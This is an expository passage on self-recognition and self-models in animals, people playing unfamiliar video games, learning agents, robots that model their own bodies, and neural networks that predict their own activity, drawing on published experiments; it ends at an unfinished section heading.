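Lenkei, Pongrácz and colleagues also placed dogs behind a wall with an opening that led to their owners. The dogs were slower to approach and try an opening too small for them than one that was big enough. They might just dislike small holes. Ruling this out requires comparing the openings with each dog's size, since a hole too small for a retriever may be comfortable for a terrier.

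Bumblebees are good subjects for testing whether animals take their own size into account, because bees of the same species vary a lot in size. In 2020 Sridhar Ravi and colleagues filmed them flying through gaps of different widths. When a gap was narrower than a bee's wingspan, the bee spent longer moving from side to side in front of it, then turned its body and went through sideways. The bees' behaviour depended on how wide the gap was compared with their own wingspan, so a rule of turning at any gap below one fixed width could not explain it for all of them.

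A bee could still have its own rule, set by growth or by knocking its wings on things. Its wingspan would then be built into its steering, much as stride length was built into the distance measure that misled the ants on stilts. To test whether a body-size rule is equally fixed, experimenters have to change the animal's size. In 2012, Kohei Sonoda and colleagues attached plastic plates to hermit crabs' shells, and the crabs changed how they turned their bodies in a narrow corridor. Hermit crabs move into new shells as they grow, so they would do badly with a fixed rule.

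A value for shell width that the crab can update and use to predict whether it will fit does a small part of what a self-model does. But the value needn't represent whose width it is, because the crab steers only one shell at a time.

### Checking the mirror before a fight

When rival wrasse fight, the larger fish usually wins and the smaller one may get hurt. Rivals often swim side by side, which gives them a rough idea of their relative size. In *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024) tested whether experience with a mirror lets wrasse judge their relative size more accurately.

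Experimenters showed photographs of unfamiliar fish to 15 fish. The strangers were 10 per cent larger than the fish viewing them, the same size, or 10 per cent smaller. At first the fish were aggressive to all three. Eight of them then lived with a mirror for a week and passed the mark test, while the other seven had no mirror. When all 15 saw new photographs, the eight were much less aggressive to the larger and equal-sized strangers than to the smaller ones. The seven stayed as aggressive as before, so the eight had not just got used to photographs.

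The eight fish also swam back and forth between the photograph and the mirror, which a partition kept them from seeing at the same time. All eight did this when the stranger was larger, and they made more trips and spent longer swimming alongside their reflections than when it was smaller. They kept returning to the photograph, which suggests they weren't just fleeing from a frightening picture.

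Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the fish had a mental image of their own size and used the mirror to check it. If so, this would be the kind of evidence the mark test can't provide, because the fish would be using what they had learned about themselves from a reflection to decide whether to fight, rather than to remove parasites.

The wrasse may instead be remembering its reflection as a rival fish. A wrasse with a new mirror spends its first days fighting an opponent that is exactly its own size and never gives way. It might learn from this that a fish of that size isn't worth attacking, and compare later strangers with the opponent it remembers. It could then return to the mirror to look at that opponent again, without knowing that the opponent was itself. Researchers could help test this by keeping control fish for a week, each beside a real fish of its own size, behind glass. If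 those fish also became choosier about whom to attack, the change would not require self-recognition.

Even on Kobayashi and colleagues' interpretation, the result shows only that self-recognition is useful, not that it is necessary, since wrasse manage without mirrors in the wild. They note that a 20 per cent difference in size may be easy for a wrasse to judge, so the mirror would matter mainly when the two fish are close in size. The experiment also did not measure whether the fish won more fights, because their opponents were photographs.

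### One scale or several?

Dogs step off the mat but don't pass the mirror test. Wrasse do pass it, although few people would rank them above dogs in self-awareness generally. Such results are hard to place on a single scale, and two recent proposals use several dimensions instead.

Browning and Veit treat self-awareness as a matter of degree and use the philosopher David DeGrazia's division of it into three kinds. *Bodily* self-awareness is awareness of one's body as distinct from its surroundings. *Social* self-awareness includes awareness of other animals as separate subjects, and *introspective* self-awareness is awareness of one's own mental states. An animal can have more of one kind than of another.

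Laurenzi and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals*, apply the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's *pattern theory of self*, which treats a self as a pattern of many related features. They list nine, including bodily processes, emotions, memory, social relations, group norms and the use of objects. None is essential, and they form no hierarchy. An octopus, for example, may have a minimal social self but a well-developed relation to its tools.

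Some evidence from people supports treating self-recognition and understanding other minds as separate abilities. Children recognise themselves in mirrors years before they understand that someone else can have a false belief, and Kohda and colleagues mention adults with brain damage who can no longer recognise themselves in a mirror but still understand other minds. This evidence doesn't fit well with Gallup's view that the two belong together.

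But a longer list doesn't by itself explain what any item on it does. Laurenzi and colleagues count a hermit crab's reliance on its shell as part of its self-pattern. That reliance alone doesn't show that the crab represents its own size, which is why attaching a plate to the shell is informative. Laurenzi and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their dimensions may be hard to measure.

The two proposals disagree about where the mirror test belongs. Browning and Veit discuss it under bodily self-awareness, and Laurenzi and colleagues under psychological and cognitive features. If Boyle is right, it doesn't fit neatly under either heading, because the important thing about "that's me" is the identification, and the property the animal then ascribes to itself could be bodily or psychological.

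They also disagree about whether some kinds of self-awareness depend on others. Kaiser, in *Taking Bodily Self-Awareness in Animals Seriously*, describes DeGrazia's argument that social and introspective self-awareness require bodily self-awareness. An animal can't deliberately find its way among the members of its group, for example, unless it is aware of its own actions. According to the pattern theory, no dimension is a foundation for the rest, although one may matter more than others in a particular species.

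Kobayashi and colleagues propose an experiment that would connect some of these abilities. Animals would face a gap very close to their own size, before and after a period with a mirror. If they judged the gap better afterwards, or went back to the mirror when they weren't sure, they would be using their reflection to solve a problem that dogs and bumblebees solve without one. Because the gap isn't a rival, remembering an opponent would help little unless the animal knew that the opponent was its own size.

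## Do people and machines learn a new task by first finding themselves in it?

A cleaner wrasse at a mirror sees one fish that might be itself, but someone starting an unfamiliar video game may see several figures and control only one of them. Players usually find out which one by pressing a key and watching what moves.

De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2023), in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, built several simple video games in which players had to identify themselves among a set of candidates to play well. The 124 human players performed nearly optimally. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train neural networks by reward, did far worse, even though they excel at much more complex games. De Freitas and colleagues call this ability to identify oneself *self-orienting* and suggest that it lets people cope flexibly with new settings.

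De Freitas and colleagues use a minimal idea of a self, which consists of a representation of one's body at a particular place and time, plus the recognition that this body is the agent. In an earlier version of the study, they describe this recognition as a "tag" on the representation. Such a tag is a self-locating state, on the second rung of the ladder.

### Three key presses

Suppose a screen shows four identical figures. The player controls one with the arrow keys. The other three are decoys, and each moves up, down, left or right at random whenever the player presses a key. A decoy matches one key press with probability 1/4 and *k* presses in a row with probability (1/4)ᵏ. After *k* presses, the expected number of decoys that have matched every press is therefore 3 × (1/4)ᵏ, and the probability that none has is (1 − (1/4)ᵏ)³.

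| Key presses | Decoys expected to match still | Chance that only the player's figure matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 95% |

An optimal player of this game would rule out any figure after a single mismatch and treat the rest as equally likely. Three presses would usually be enough.

The player's choice of keys can matter. If one decoy drifts steadily to the right, pressing the right arrow ten times won't distinguish it from the player's figure, but pressing the up arrow once will. A player who doesn't know what the keys do can press one key repeatedly and look for a figure that keeps moving the same way. The first press then rules out none of the figures, so this player always needs one more press than the table shows.

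Comparing a command with its effects resembles what an electric fish's brain does with a corollary discharge. The fish's brain only has to cancel whatever follows the command, but the player has to identify one figure and remember which it was so that she can move it where she wants.

A learner doesn't need to find itself if its figure is always the red one. It can learn to steer the red figure without representing that figure as its own. Many video games keep the same main character throughout, which may explain how an algorithm can master a complex game and still be bad at finding itself. The learner needs a self-locating state when its figure changes from round to round and looks like the others, just as a rat needs a memory when an experimenter tosses a coin to decide where the rat starts.

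Even then, a learner could succeed by pressing the right arrow three times at the start of every round and then steering whichever figure had moved right three times. It wouldn't need to remember these key presses, because they would always be the same. It would still have to keep track of the figure afterwards, but it could do that without any thought like "that's me".

A player who finds her figure in a game may not have found *herself*. Her body is in a chair, and the figure is something she controls, like a cursor that people find by wiggling the mouse. This objection is weaker for a learning algorithm, since the figure is the only body it has in the game. For people, the games directly test the ability to find what one controls, but not whether people use the same ability to locate their own bodies.

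### Paul's proposal

The philosopher L. A. Paul, who worked on the games with De Freitas, calls the player's task "the avatar problem" in *The computational self*. Paul argues that people perform the same computation in ordinary life when they combine what they see and feel with representations of themselves from outside, such as the dot on a phone's map.

Paul, Ullman and colleagues (2023) extend this to new problems in general. On their account, someone who faces an unexpected problem has to work out what environments she could be in, locate herself in the right one, and frame the problem from there. They call this *centering*, and they call shifting to a new location to reframe a problem *re-centering*. By their definition, an agent that can do both has a self. They think building this ability into a machine could be an important step towards one that can "think for itself".

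*Reverse-engineering the Self*, Zhou's (2023) slides on their work, describes a woman who wakes in a dark, unfamiliar room and feels her way to a lamp. She glances at the clock, realises she is late for a meeting where she is due to speak, and rushes out. She presumably knew all along when the meeting was. She learned from the clock where she was in time, and that changed what she had to do. The example supports Paul's proposal, though it also fits Morgan's narrower argument that people who keep appointments need some way to represent "now".

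To make the idea precise, Paul and colleagues use a *partially observable Markov decision process*. This is a standard model of an agent that can't see everything relevant, so it keeps a probability for each state the world might be in and updates these as it acts and observes. With four identical figures, the unknown state is which one the player controls:

1. Before she presses anything, each figure has a probability of 1/4.
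2. She presses the up arrow, and the first and third figures move up.
3. The probabilities become 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 0.
4. She presses the left arrow, and only the third figure moves left, so its probability becomes 1.

Zhou writes that Paul and colleagues extend this model by separating the state of the world (which objects are where) from the state of the agent (where it is). They also let the agent switch to a different model when its current one no longer fits. The example shows that the ordinary model can find the right figure without this separation, so self-orienting doesn't require it. The separation might still save work, as a marker on a map does.

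Many new problems contain nothing that represents the solver. In the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, published in 2019, for example, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average. The solver doesn't need to locate herself in the grid to see that every blue square has turned red.

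Paul could reply that the solver still locates herself among possibilities, by finding out which of many possible puzzles she faces. Paul does hold that a self has a location in possibility as well as in space and time. But if learning a rule counts as locating oneself, then solving a new problem starts with locating oneself almost by definition. A narrower claim is easier to test, namely that when a scene contains several things the agent might be, the agent should learn faster if it first works out which one it is.

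### What else people bring to a game

People may know more about games than the algorithms did, or adapt faster to anything new. If so, the algorithms did badly at finding themselves for the same reason they do badly at many other new tasks.

People use a lot of general knowledge when they play. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues gave 40 people a small platform game without telling them the goal or which figure was theirs. They finished in just under a minute, after about 3,000 key inputs. Another 40 people played the same game with meaningless textures in place of the pictures, and took two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning algorithm designed to seek out surprises needed about 4 million inputs for either version. It had no knowledge of princesses or ladders, so removing the pictures didn't slow it down.

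Dubey and colleagues then hid different kinds of information in a larger game, with 120 new players for each version. The times below are averages.

| What the players saw | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Plain blocks, with dummy blocks hiding which were objects | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual clues hidden, as well as which surfaces could be climbed or stood on | 20 minutes |

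In the hardest version, the left arrow still moved the player's figure left, so players could presumably still find themselves by pressing keys. Yet they took eleven times as long to finish as in the original and died 40 times on average instead of about three. So finding oneself is at most a small part of playing this game well. The experiment doesn't show how small, because Dubey and colleagues didn't measure how long people took to find their figure.

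The two explanations also overlap. A person starting a new game expects that she will control one of the figures, that it will remain the same figure, and that each key will do the same thing every time. These expectations are general knowledge about games, and they are also most of what self-orienting requires. An algorithm that has to learn them from rewards could need a very large number of rounds before the three key presses helped it.

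### Two games with the same arithmetic

To separate the explanations, researchers would need a game that requires the same inference about something other than the player. Suppose a bright ring marks the player's own figure. Four other figures move around while arrows flash at the edge of the screen. One always follows the arrows, and the other three move at random. The player has to catch the one that follows the arrows.

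The table of key presses also works for this game if the player counts arrows instead of presses. The arrows could replay the keys that an earlier player pressed while trying to find himself, so that both players would get evidence of the same quality. If an algorithm did equally badly at both games, its problem would be remembering and comparing movements. If it learned to catch the obedient figure but couldn't find its own, its problem would be specifically with self-orienting.

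Players of the catching game can't choose the arrows, whereas players looking for themselves choose which keys to press. If players of the catching game could choose the arrows, one of the four figures would go wherever they told it to. They would then be controlling that figure, which would make the catching game another self-finding game.

Another test is to put the ring on the player's own figure in the original self-finding game. If an algorithm then learned as quickly as people do, it must have been held back by not knowing which figure it was. If it was still thousands of times slower, it lacked something else as well. Researchers could also train an algorithm on many different catching games. If this helped it find itself, that would favour the view that it had lacked a general ability to adapt.

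### A component that finds the controllable part of the screen

Five years before the self-finding study, researchers had already tried giving a learning algorithm something like the ring. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, worked with Atari games such as *Freeway*, in which the player controls a chicken but not the cars on the road. They added a component that works as follows:

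1. It receives two successive images of the screen and has to guess which action the algorithm took between them.
2. It divides the screen into a grid of 9 by 9 squares and gives each square a weight. Its guess depends mostly on the squares with the most weight.
3. The cars' movements give no clue to the action, but the chicken's do. As the component learns to guess better, it shifts weight to the chicken.
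4. The square with the most weight becomes its estimate of where the algorithm's figure is.

The estimate was typically one or two squares off. The algorithm used it to judge how new each place was, and earned a bonus of 1/√*n* for its *n*th visit there, or 1 point for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth.

Choi and colleagues trained each version for 100 million steps. The last column shows the algorithm's scores when it got its true location from the game's memory instead of from the component.

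| Game | Without the component | With the component | With the true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 7.2 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| *Hero* | 34,352 | 36,827 | 36,765 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 13 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
| *Private Eye* | 574 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,401 | 5,169 | 6,113 |

It also learned faster, scoring 4,100 in *Montezuma's Revenge* after 50 million steps, whereas the original algorithm had made almost no progress after 100 million. The gain was largest in games with rare rewards, where a learner most needs an incentive to explore.

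Any bonus at all might have produced part of the gain. To check this, Choi and colleagues gave another version a bonus for unfamiliar images of the whole screen, and it scored only 412 in *Montezuma's Revenge* and nothing in *Freeway*. But the successful version counted visits by a combination of the figure's location, the room it was in and the points it had earned so far. To measure what the location contributed, one would have to remove it from the count and keep the other two.

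Finding the figure wasn't necessary either. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a rival method, random network distillation, did about as well as theirs in *Montezuma's Revenge*. That method rewards a learner for reaching screens that a second network can't yet predict, and it doesn't locate anything.

The network that chose the actions took only the screen as input. The estimated location affected it only by changing its rewards during training, so switching off the location estimator after training would not have changed how the algorithm played. This is a clear case of the distinction Baker and colleagues draw between solving a maze and learning to solve it, since the self-locating state helped only with the learning.

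The component would also fail with the four identical figures, because it weights each square by how that square looks in the current image, and figures that look alike would get about the same weight. It learns what its own figure looks like over millions of steps. The cleaner wrasse may learn its own face in a similar way, though in only days.

### Games without instructions

The algorithms that failed in 2023 are a poor guide to what machines can do now, because many newer agents are large language models, which have vast general knowledge and can adapt during a game without retraining.

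The best-known test of such agents on unfamiliar games is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It has 135 games, 25 of them public. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells it what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. The foundation accepts a game only if at least two of ten people can finish it the first time they see it.

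When the foundation released the games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) report in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra finished 12 of the 25 public games with one harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and all 25 with another. These results aren't directly comparable with the 0.50 per cent, which came from harder, private games. The second harness lets Astra keep more of its earlier reasoning, so memory probably accounts for much of the difference between the harnesses.

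An agent that does this well must be able to find its own figure in games that have one, but the scores don't measure how it does so or how much this helps. Some games have no such figure. In FT09, small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour, according to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* (2026). The player solves the game by changing tiles, none of which represents the player.

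When a game has a figure for the agent to control, the figure is often easy to find because nothing moves until the agent acts. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the games released by then were deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so they had no randomly moving decoys. If only one thing moves when the agent presses a key, a single press may be enough to identify the figure.

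Most delays in an agent finding itself would also be hard to see in its score. The score for a level is the number of actions people need divided by the number the agent takes, squared, and later levels count for more. Suppose that people need 10 actions for the first of five levels, and an agent takes 15 because it spends 5 looking for itself. It scores (10/15)², or 44 per cent, on that level. The first level makes up a fifteenth of the total, so if the agent matches people on the other four, it scores about 96 per cent for the game. An agent that never found itself might score zero, but an agent that never worked out the goal would too, and the score wouldn't distinguish between them.

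Players' comments during a game might be better evidence. Liu and colleagues asked people to think aloud, and collected 144 successful games from 64 players, along with 250 attempts by language models. They noted when each player first recognised each rule. People recognised 4 per cent of rules before seeing them in action, and the language models between about 6 and 13 per cent. Both also relied on comparisons with familiar games. One model, for example, likened a puzzle to peg solitaire. General knowledge helps current agents, as the rival explanation would predict, but this doesn't show that they could do without self-orienting.

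The recordings also include a few cases where a player might confuse one figure with another. In G50T, a grey clone replays the player's own moves, so it is much easier to mistake for the player's figure than something that moves at random would be. One participant at first described the clone as following them. They had already decided which figure was theirs, though they didn't yet understand how the clone worked.

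## Do robots and neural networks do better with a model of themselves?

A video game player can use her character as soon as she finds it, because it already works. A robot may easily identify its own body but still misjudge the length of its legs. Engineers usually supply information about the robot's body in advance, but they can also leave it out or let the robot learn it. Robots therefore allow an unusually direct test of whether a self-model is useful.

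### A robot that works out its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that started out without knowing how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor on each joint, and two sensors for the tilt of its body. It learned its shape in a loop:

1. *Act.* The robot makes a movement, at first a random one, and records how its body tilts.
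2. *Fit.* A search program produces 15 candidate models of the body that roughly account for the tilts so far.
3. *Choose.* The robot looks for the movement on which the candidates disagree most. If one model predicts that raising a leg will tip the body 20 degrees and another predicts no tipping, raising that leg will count against one of them.
4. *Plan.* After 16 rounds, the robot takes the best model, uses it to search for a way of walking, and walks.

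The researchers then removed part of a leg. The robot repeated the loop, starting from the model it already had, and found a gait that suited its new shape. The researchers ran this version and two simpler ones 30 times each, before and after the damage.

| How the robot chose its 16 movements | Runs that found the right body plan | Average error in the damaged leg's length |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with one fit at the end | 23% | 5.6 cm |
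| At random, with a new fit after each | 27% | 4.6 cm |
| Where the models disagreed most | 43% | 2.2 cm |

Choosing informative movements clearly helped, although the robot still got its body plan wrong more than half the time. But all three versions had a self-model, so the table doesn't show what a robot gains by having one. On that question, Bongard and his colleagues argued that recovering by physical trial and error takes hundreds or thousands of tests, which is too slow and risky for a real machine.

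### Learning a body from video

Bongard's robot chose among possible arrangements of limbs, but newer robots can learn their shape with fewer assumptions. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, had a robot arm with four joints move at random in front of one ordinary camera. A neural network learned to predict from the joint angles whether the arm occupied a given point in space and whether the camera could see it there. Software combined these predictions into a silhouette, and training reduced the difference between this silhouette and the real one.

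The researchers trained the network on 10,000 images and tested it on 2,000 others. It predicted the new images better than a method that picked the training image with the most similar joint angles, so it had done more than memorise pictures. Using the model, the arm could trace a spiral and steer around obstacles without engineers supplying any equations.

To simulate damage, Hu and colleagues fitted the robot arm with a bent part. The arm's silhouette no longer matched the model's predictions, which revealed that something was wrong. Updating the model with new images reduced the error. However, that error measures how well the model predicts images, and a robot also needs to predict where its hand will be.

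Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a model can fit images well and still be wrong about the robot's geometry, since an arm twice as big and twice as far away would look the same to a single camera. Their method learns the arm's appearance from several viewpoints, then locates the axis of each joint from a few measured positions of the arm's tip. On a real arm with six joints, it predicted the tip's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the arm's standard model. In this case, a robot did better with a model fitted to its own body than with one based on its specifications. Hand-made models also become less accurate as joints wear and parts fail, according to *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025).

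Legged robots can learn about themselves from on-board sensors. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a robot with 12 joints that used a camera it carried to learn how its body would move, with no prior information about its shape or its task. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes a method that uses motion-sensor readings, without a camera, to work out which limbs a robot has lost. The readings are taken while the robot tries to walk in its usual way, because random test movements could damage it further.

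*Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) reports that blurred and noisy camera images made robots worse at predicting their own shape, planning movements and recovering from damage. Cleaning up the images restored performance almost to its original level.

These models don't identify the body they represent as the robot's own. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, notes that the work on both the arm and the robot with the on-board camera assumes that the robot's body has already been identified. Software picked out the arm by its colour. If the arm's network had trained on another robot's silhouettes and joint angles, it would have learned an equally good model of that robot. The arm's model counts as a *self*-model because the planner that uses it controls the same arm. The survey also describes a way for a humanoid robot to find its body among several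 others by looking for the one that moves when it issues a command, much as players do in self-orienting games.

### The same data, with and without a self-model

Testing whether a self-model helps requires two learners with the same experience. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with six simulated robots in *On the origins of self-modeling*. One learner used a robot's recorded movements for ordinary reinforcement learning. The other used the same amount of data to train a self-model that predicted the robot's next posture and speed from its present state and action. This learner then practised inside the model, without moving the robot again.

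With only 1,000 recorded steps, the self-model's advantage was greater for robots with more joints, and the number of joints statistically accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in that advantage (R² = 0.90). On a real robot with 12 joints and 6,000 steps of data, Kwiatkowski and colleagues report an improvement of 3,000 per cent. The figure is that large partly because the comparison robot never managed to walk forward. The self-model also allowed a simulated robot to learn to jump without collecting new data.

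This is good evidence that the model is useful, but the relationship with joints is based on only six robots, which also differed in other ways, such as how easily they fell over. The model helped by providing extra practice, which any accurate simulator would do. A simulator of a ball would presumably help a robot learn to juggle in the same way.

A model of one's own body has one advantage over a model of a ball, because the body takes part in every task. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that this is why it helps to keep knowledge of the body separate from knowledge of any particular task. Their model doesn't fully separate the two, though, because it predicts how the robot moves on a particular floor. Its predictions would presumably be wrong on ice, even if the body hadn't changed.

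### Eight trials and no diagnosis

Bongard's robot had to work out what had happened to its leg. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, built a six-legged robot that recovers without doing so. Before it ever walks, a computer simulates millions of gaits. It sorts them by how much of the time each leg spends on the ground, and keeps the fastest of each type. This gives the robot a store of about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed. If the robot later slows down, it does the following:

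1. It tries a gait that looks promising and measures its speed.
2. If the gait was supposed to reach 0.30 metres per second and reaches only 0.05, the robot lowers its prediction for that gait and for similar ones.
3. It chooses another gait, weighing high predictions against the value of trying something uncertain.
4. It stops when it has found a gait that reaches at least 90 per cent of the best speed it still predicts for any gait.

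The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

| Damage | Standard gait | Gait the robot found |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The robot typically needed about a minute and eight trials. A robot arm with eight joints recovered from 14 kinds of damage, usually in under 30 seconds. So trial and error doesn't always take the hundreds of tests that Bongard and his colleagues had thought necessary.

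But the robot's stored gaits came from a detailed simulation of its intact body. When Cully and colleagues removed those gaits and had a standard search method adjust the 36 numbers that define a gait, the search found none that worked. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can recover without diagnosing the damage, but not that it can recover without information about its body.

The store of gaits might count as a self-model, because the robot updates it and uses it for prediction. After the robot loses a leg, the gaits that depend on that leg get low scores. An observer could work out from the scores which leg is missing, although the robot never does. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent's "active self" as everything it represents about what it can do and bring about. By that definition, the gaits and their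 scores would be part of the robot's active self.

They represent the robot's abilities but not its shape, so the robot can't use them to predict whether it would fit under a table or which way it would fall. With a model of its body, it could predict such things without more trials, just as Kwiatkowski's simulated robot could learn to jump. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) extended the trial-and-error approach to damaged robots that had to get past obstacles. The robots recovered most of their ability to move, again using behaviours prepared in a simulation of the intact robot.

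*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes a trade-off between two ways for a robot to adapt to damage. Modelling its body takes a lot of data but can handle very large changes. Adapting its behaviour directly often requires the damaged robot to still be similar to the simulated one.

### A code with no labels

Some walking robots adapt using their recent movements, without testing gaits or fitting a model of their shape. Ashish Kumar and colleagues described a well-known example in 2021. They trained a robot in simulation while varying its load, the strength of its motors and the friction of the ground. One network compressed these values into a short list of numbers, and a second used the list to control the robot's walking. A third then learned to estimate the list from the robot's last half second of movement. A real robot isn't given the true values, so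 it uses this estimate, which changes as it walks.

No number in the list stands for the load or for a particular motor. The list may not even separate the robot's properties from those of its surroundings. A weak motor and soft ground might both shorten the robot's stride, and if the same correction works for both, the controller doesn't need to distinguish them.

The list combines information about the robot's body with information about the ground. The controller uses it to choose movements, never to predict what the body will do. That makes the list more like the desert ant's vector to its nest than like the model in Hu's robot arm. In Kumar's simulations, a controller that estimated the labelled physical values directly did worse than the one with the unlabelled list, so a more explicit description of the body isn't always more useful.

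Robots can also perform worse when they don't separate body from world. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* describes a controller called SplitAdapter. Its developers argue that using a single code for both confuses the weight of a carried object with errors in the robot's model of its own body, which makes the robot worse at handling heavy loads. If they are right, a robot that carries things benefits from representing its body separately from what it holds, because the two causes call for different responses. Such a robot would represent more about itself than one with only a built-in point of view.

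### Looking for one's own mistakes

A self-model can also describe what happens inside the system that has it. In 2018 Nick Haber, Damian Mrowca and colleagues put a simulated agent in a room with toys and gave it no task. One of its networks, the *world-model*, learned how the agent's actions changed what it saw. Another, which they called the *self-model*, learned to predict how large the world-model's errors would be after each possible action. The agent favoured actions with large predicted errors.

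At first the world-model had trouble predicting even the agent's own movements. Once it had learned to predict those, its errors were largest near the toys, and the agent began to approach and play with them. The agent spent much more time with the toys than one that moved at random, and its world-model became better at predicting how objects move.

Random movement is a weak baseline, since a random agent seldom touches a toy. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary reinforcement learner rewarded whenever its world-model made an error. It would learn to estimate how much error each action would lead to, because error is its reward. So the self-model may be no more than the usual estimate of future reward, with the world-model's error as the reward.

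An agent's prediction errors still carry information about the agent. Two agents with different histories would find different things hard to predict, and each would seek out what it had yet to learn. Neither would need to represent whose errors they were, because each receives only its own. However, errors do not always show where there is something to learn. An agent watching a screen of static could keep making errors without ever improving.

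Kahl and colleagues gave a simulated agent a related signal, a "sense of control" that depends on how accurate its predictions about its own actions are. The signal helped the agent balance two levels of control as conditions became less predictable: correcting individual movements and changing its overall approach. A skater on rough ground, for example, can correct each wobble or slow down. The signal helped only if the agent gave suitable weight to the information from each level.

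### Steering a spotlight

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, which he calls an *attention schema*. In 2021, he and Andrew Wilterson tested this idea on an artificial agent. The agent had to catch a ball on a noisy display, and it could move a spotlight of attention to see a small part of the display better. One version of the agent also had an attention schema, which represented where the spotlight was.

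With the schema, the agent learned to follow the ball and catch it. When Wilterson and Graziano disabled the schema after training, performance fell sharply. When they left it out from the start, the agent had trouble learning. The schema therefore helped with both doing the task and learning to do it, which Baker and colleagues distinguish. In principle the agent had enough information to learn the task without the schema, so the schema was useful but not necessary.

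The result is less surprising if we think of the schema as a self-locating state. An agent that can't see its attention spotlight directly has to keep track of the spotlight's position to move it from the third column to the seventh. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) later tested when an agent would develop such a state without being given one. They trained agents with spare capacity that had no assigned use. The harder it was for an agent to determine where its attention was, the more of this capacity it used to keep track.

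In Wilterson and Graziano's experiment, the agent received the schema as extra information rather than as an extra task during training. Any other signal of the spotlight's position would presumably have helped as much, but it would also have functioned as an attention schema. The agent could not have used a signal about something else, such as the ball's colour, to work out how far to move the spotlight.

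### Networks that predict their own activity

An extra task is exactly what Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave their networks. The main task was to classify handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews. Some networks also had to predict the activity of their own *hidden units*, the units between input and output. Training reduced a combined error:

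total error = *w*₁ × classification error + *w*₂ × average of (*â* − *a*)²

Here *a* is the activity of a hidden unit, *â* is the network's prediction of it, and the two weights set how much each task matters.

Training a network to predict its own activity can reduce the prediction error in two ways. Suppose a unit's activity is 2 and the network predicts it by multiplying it by 0.7. The prediction is 1.4, and the squared error is 0.36. Training can move the 0.7 closer to 1, which makes the network better at predicting. It can also reduce the activity from 2 to 1, which lowers the squared error to 0.09 even though the network still multiplies by 0.7. Premakumar and colleagues proposed that a network trained this way would therefore become simpler and easier to predict.

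The self-predicting networks became simpler in all three tasks. The weights in their last layer varied less, and they had a lower *real log canonical threshold*, a measure of how many parameters a network effectively uses. This measure generally fell further when self-prediction counted for more in training.

The networks' accuracy on their main task improved slightly for film reviews, but in most other cases it stayed about the same or fell a little. When self-prediction was weighted too heavily, the smallest digit-recognition networks failed to learn the digits properly.

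Premakumar and colleagues compared these networks only with networks that had no extra task. Other extra tasks can also change how a network learns, and engineers already make networks simpler by penalising large weights. Researchers could instead train a network to predict the activity of a different, fixed network that sees the same picture. Simplifying its own activity wouldn't make that task easier. If it still became as simple as the self-predicting networks, the benefit would come from having a second task, not from self-prediction.

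The digit networks' task was also a very easy test of self-knowledge, because the layer that predicted the hidden units received their activity directly and could have made perfect predictions by copying its input. Nothing in the network used the predictions, so the researchers could remove the part that made them before measuring the network's complexity. The self-model may have influenced training, but the network didn't use it afterward, much like the component that located the player's figure in Atari games.

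Premakumar and colleagues also suggest that networks trained to predict themselves would be easier for others to predict, and so better at cooperating. They report that attention schemas helped agents only modestly when they worked alone but greatly when they had to cooperate. Their own experiments included no second agent, so they don't show whether greater simplicity explains the benefit to cooperation. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) proposes a more active approach, in which a network intervenes on itself and learns from the results, much as Bongard's robot learned its shape by testing it.

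### Agents that predict what they will do

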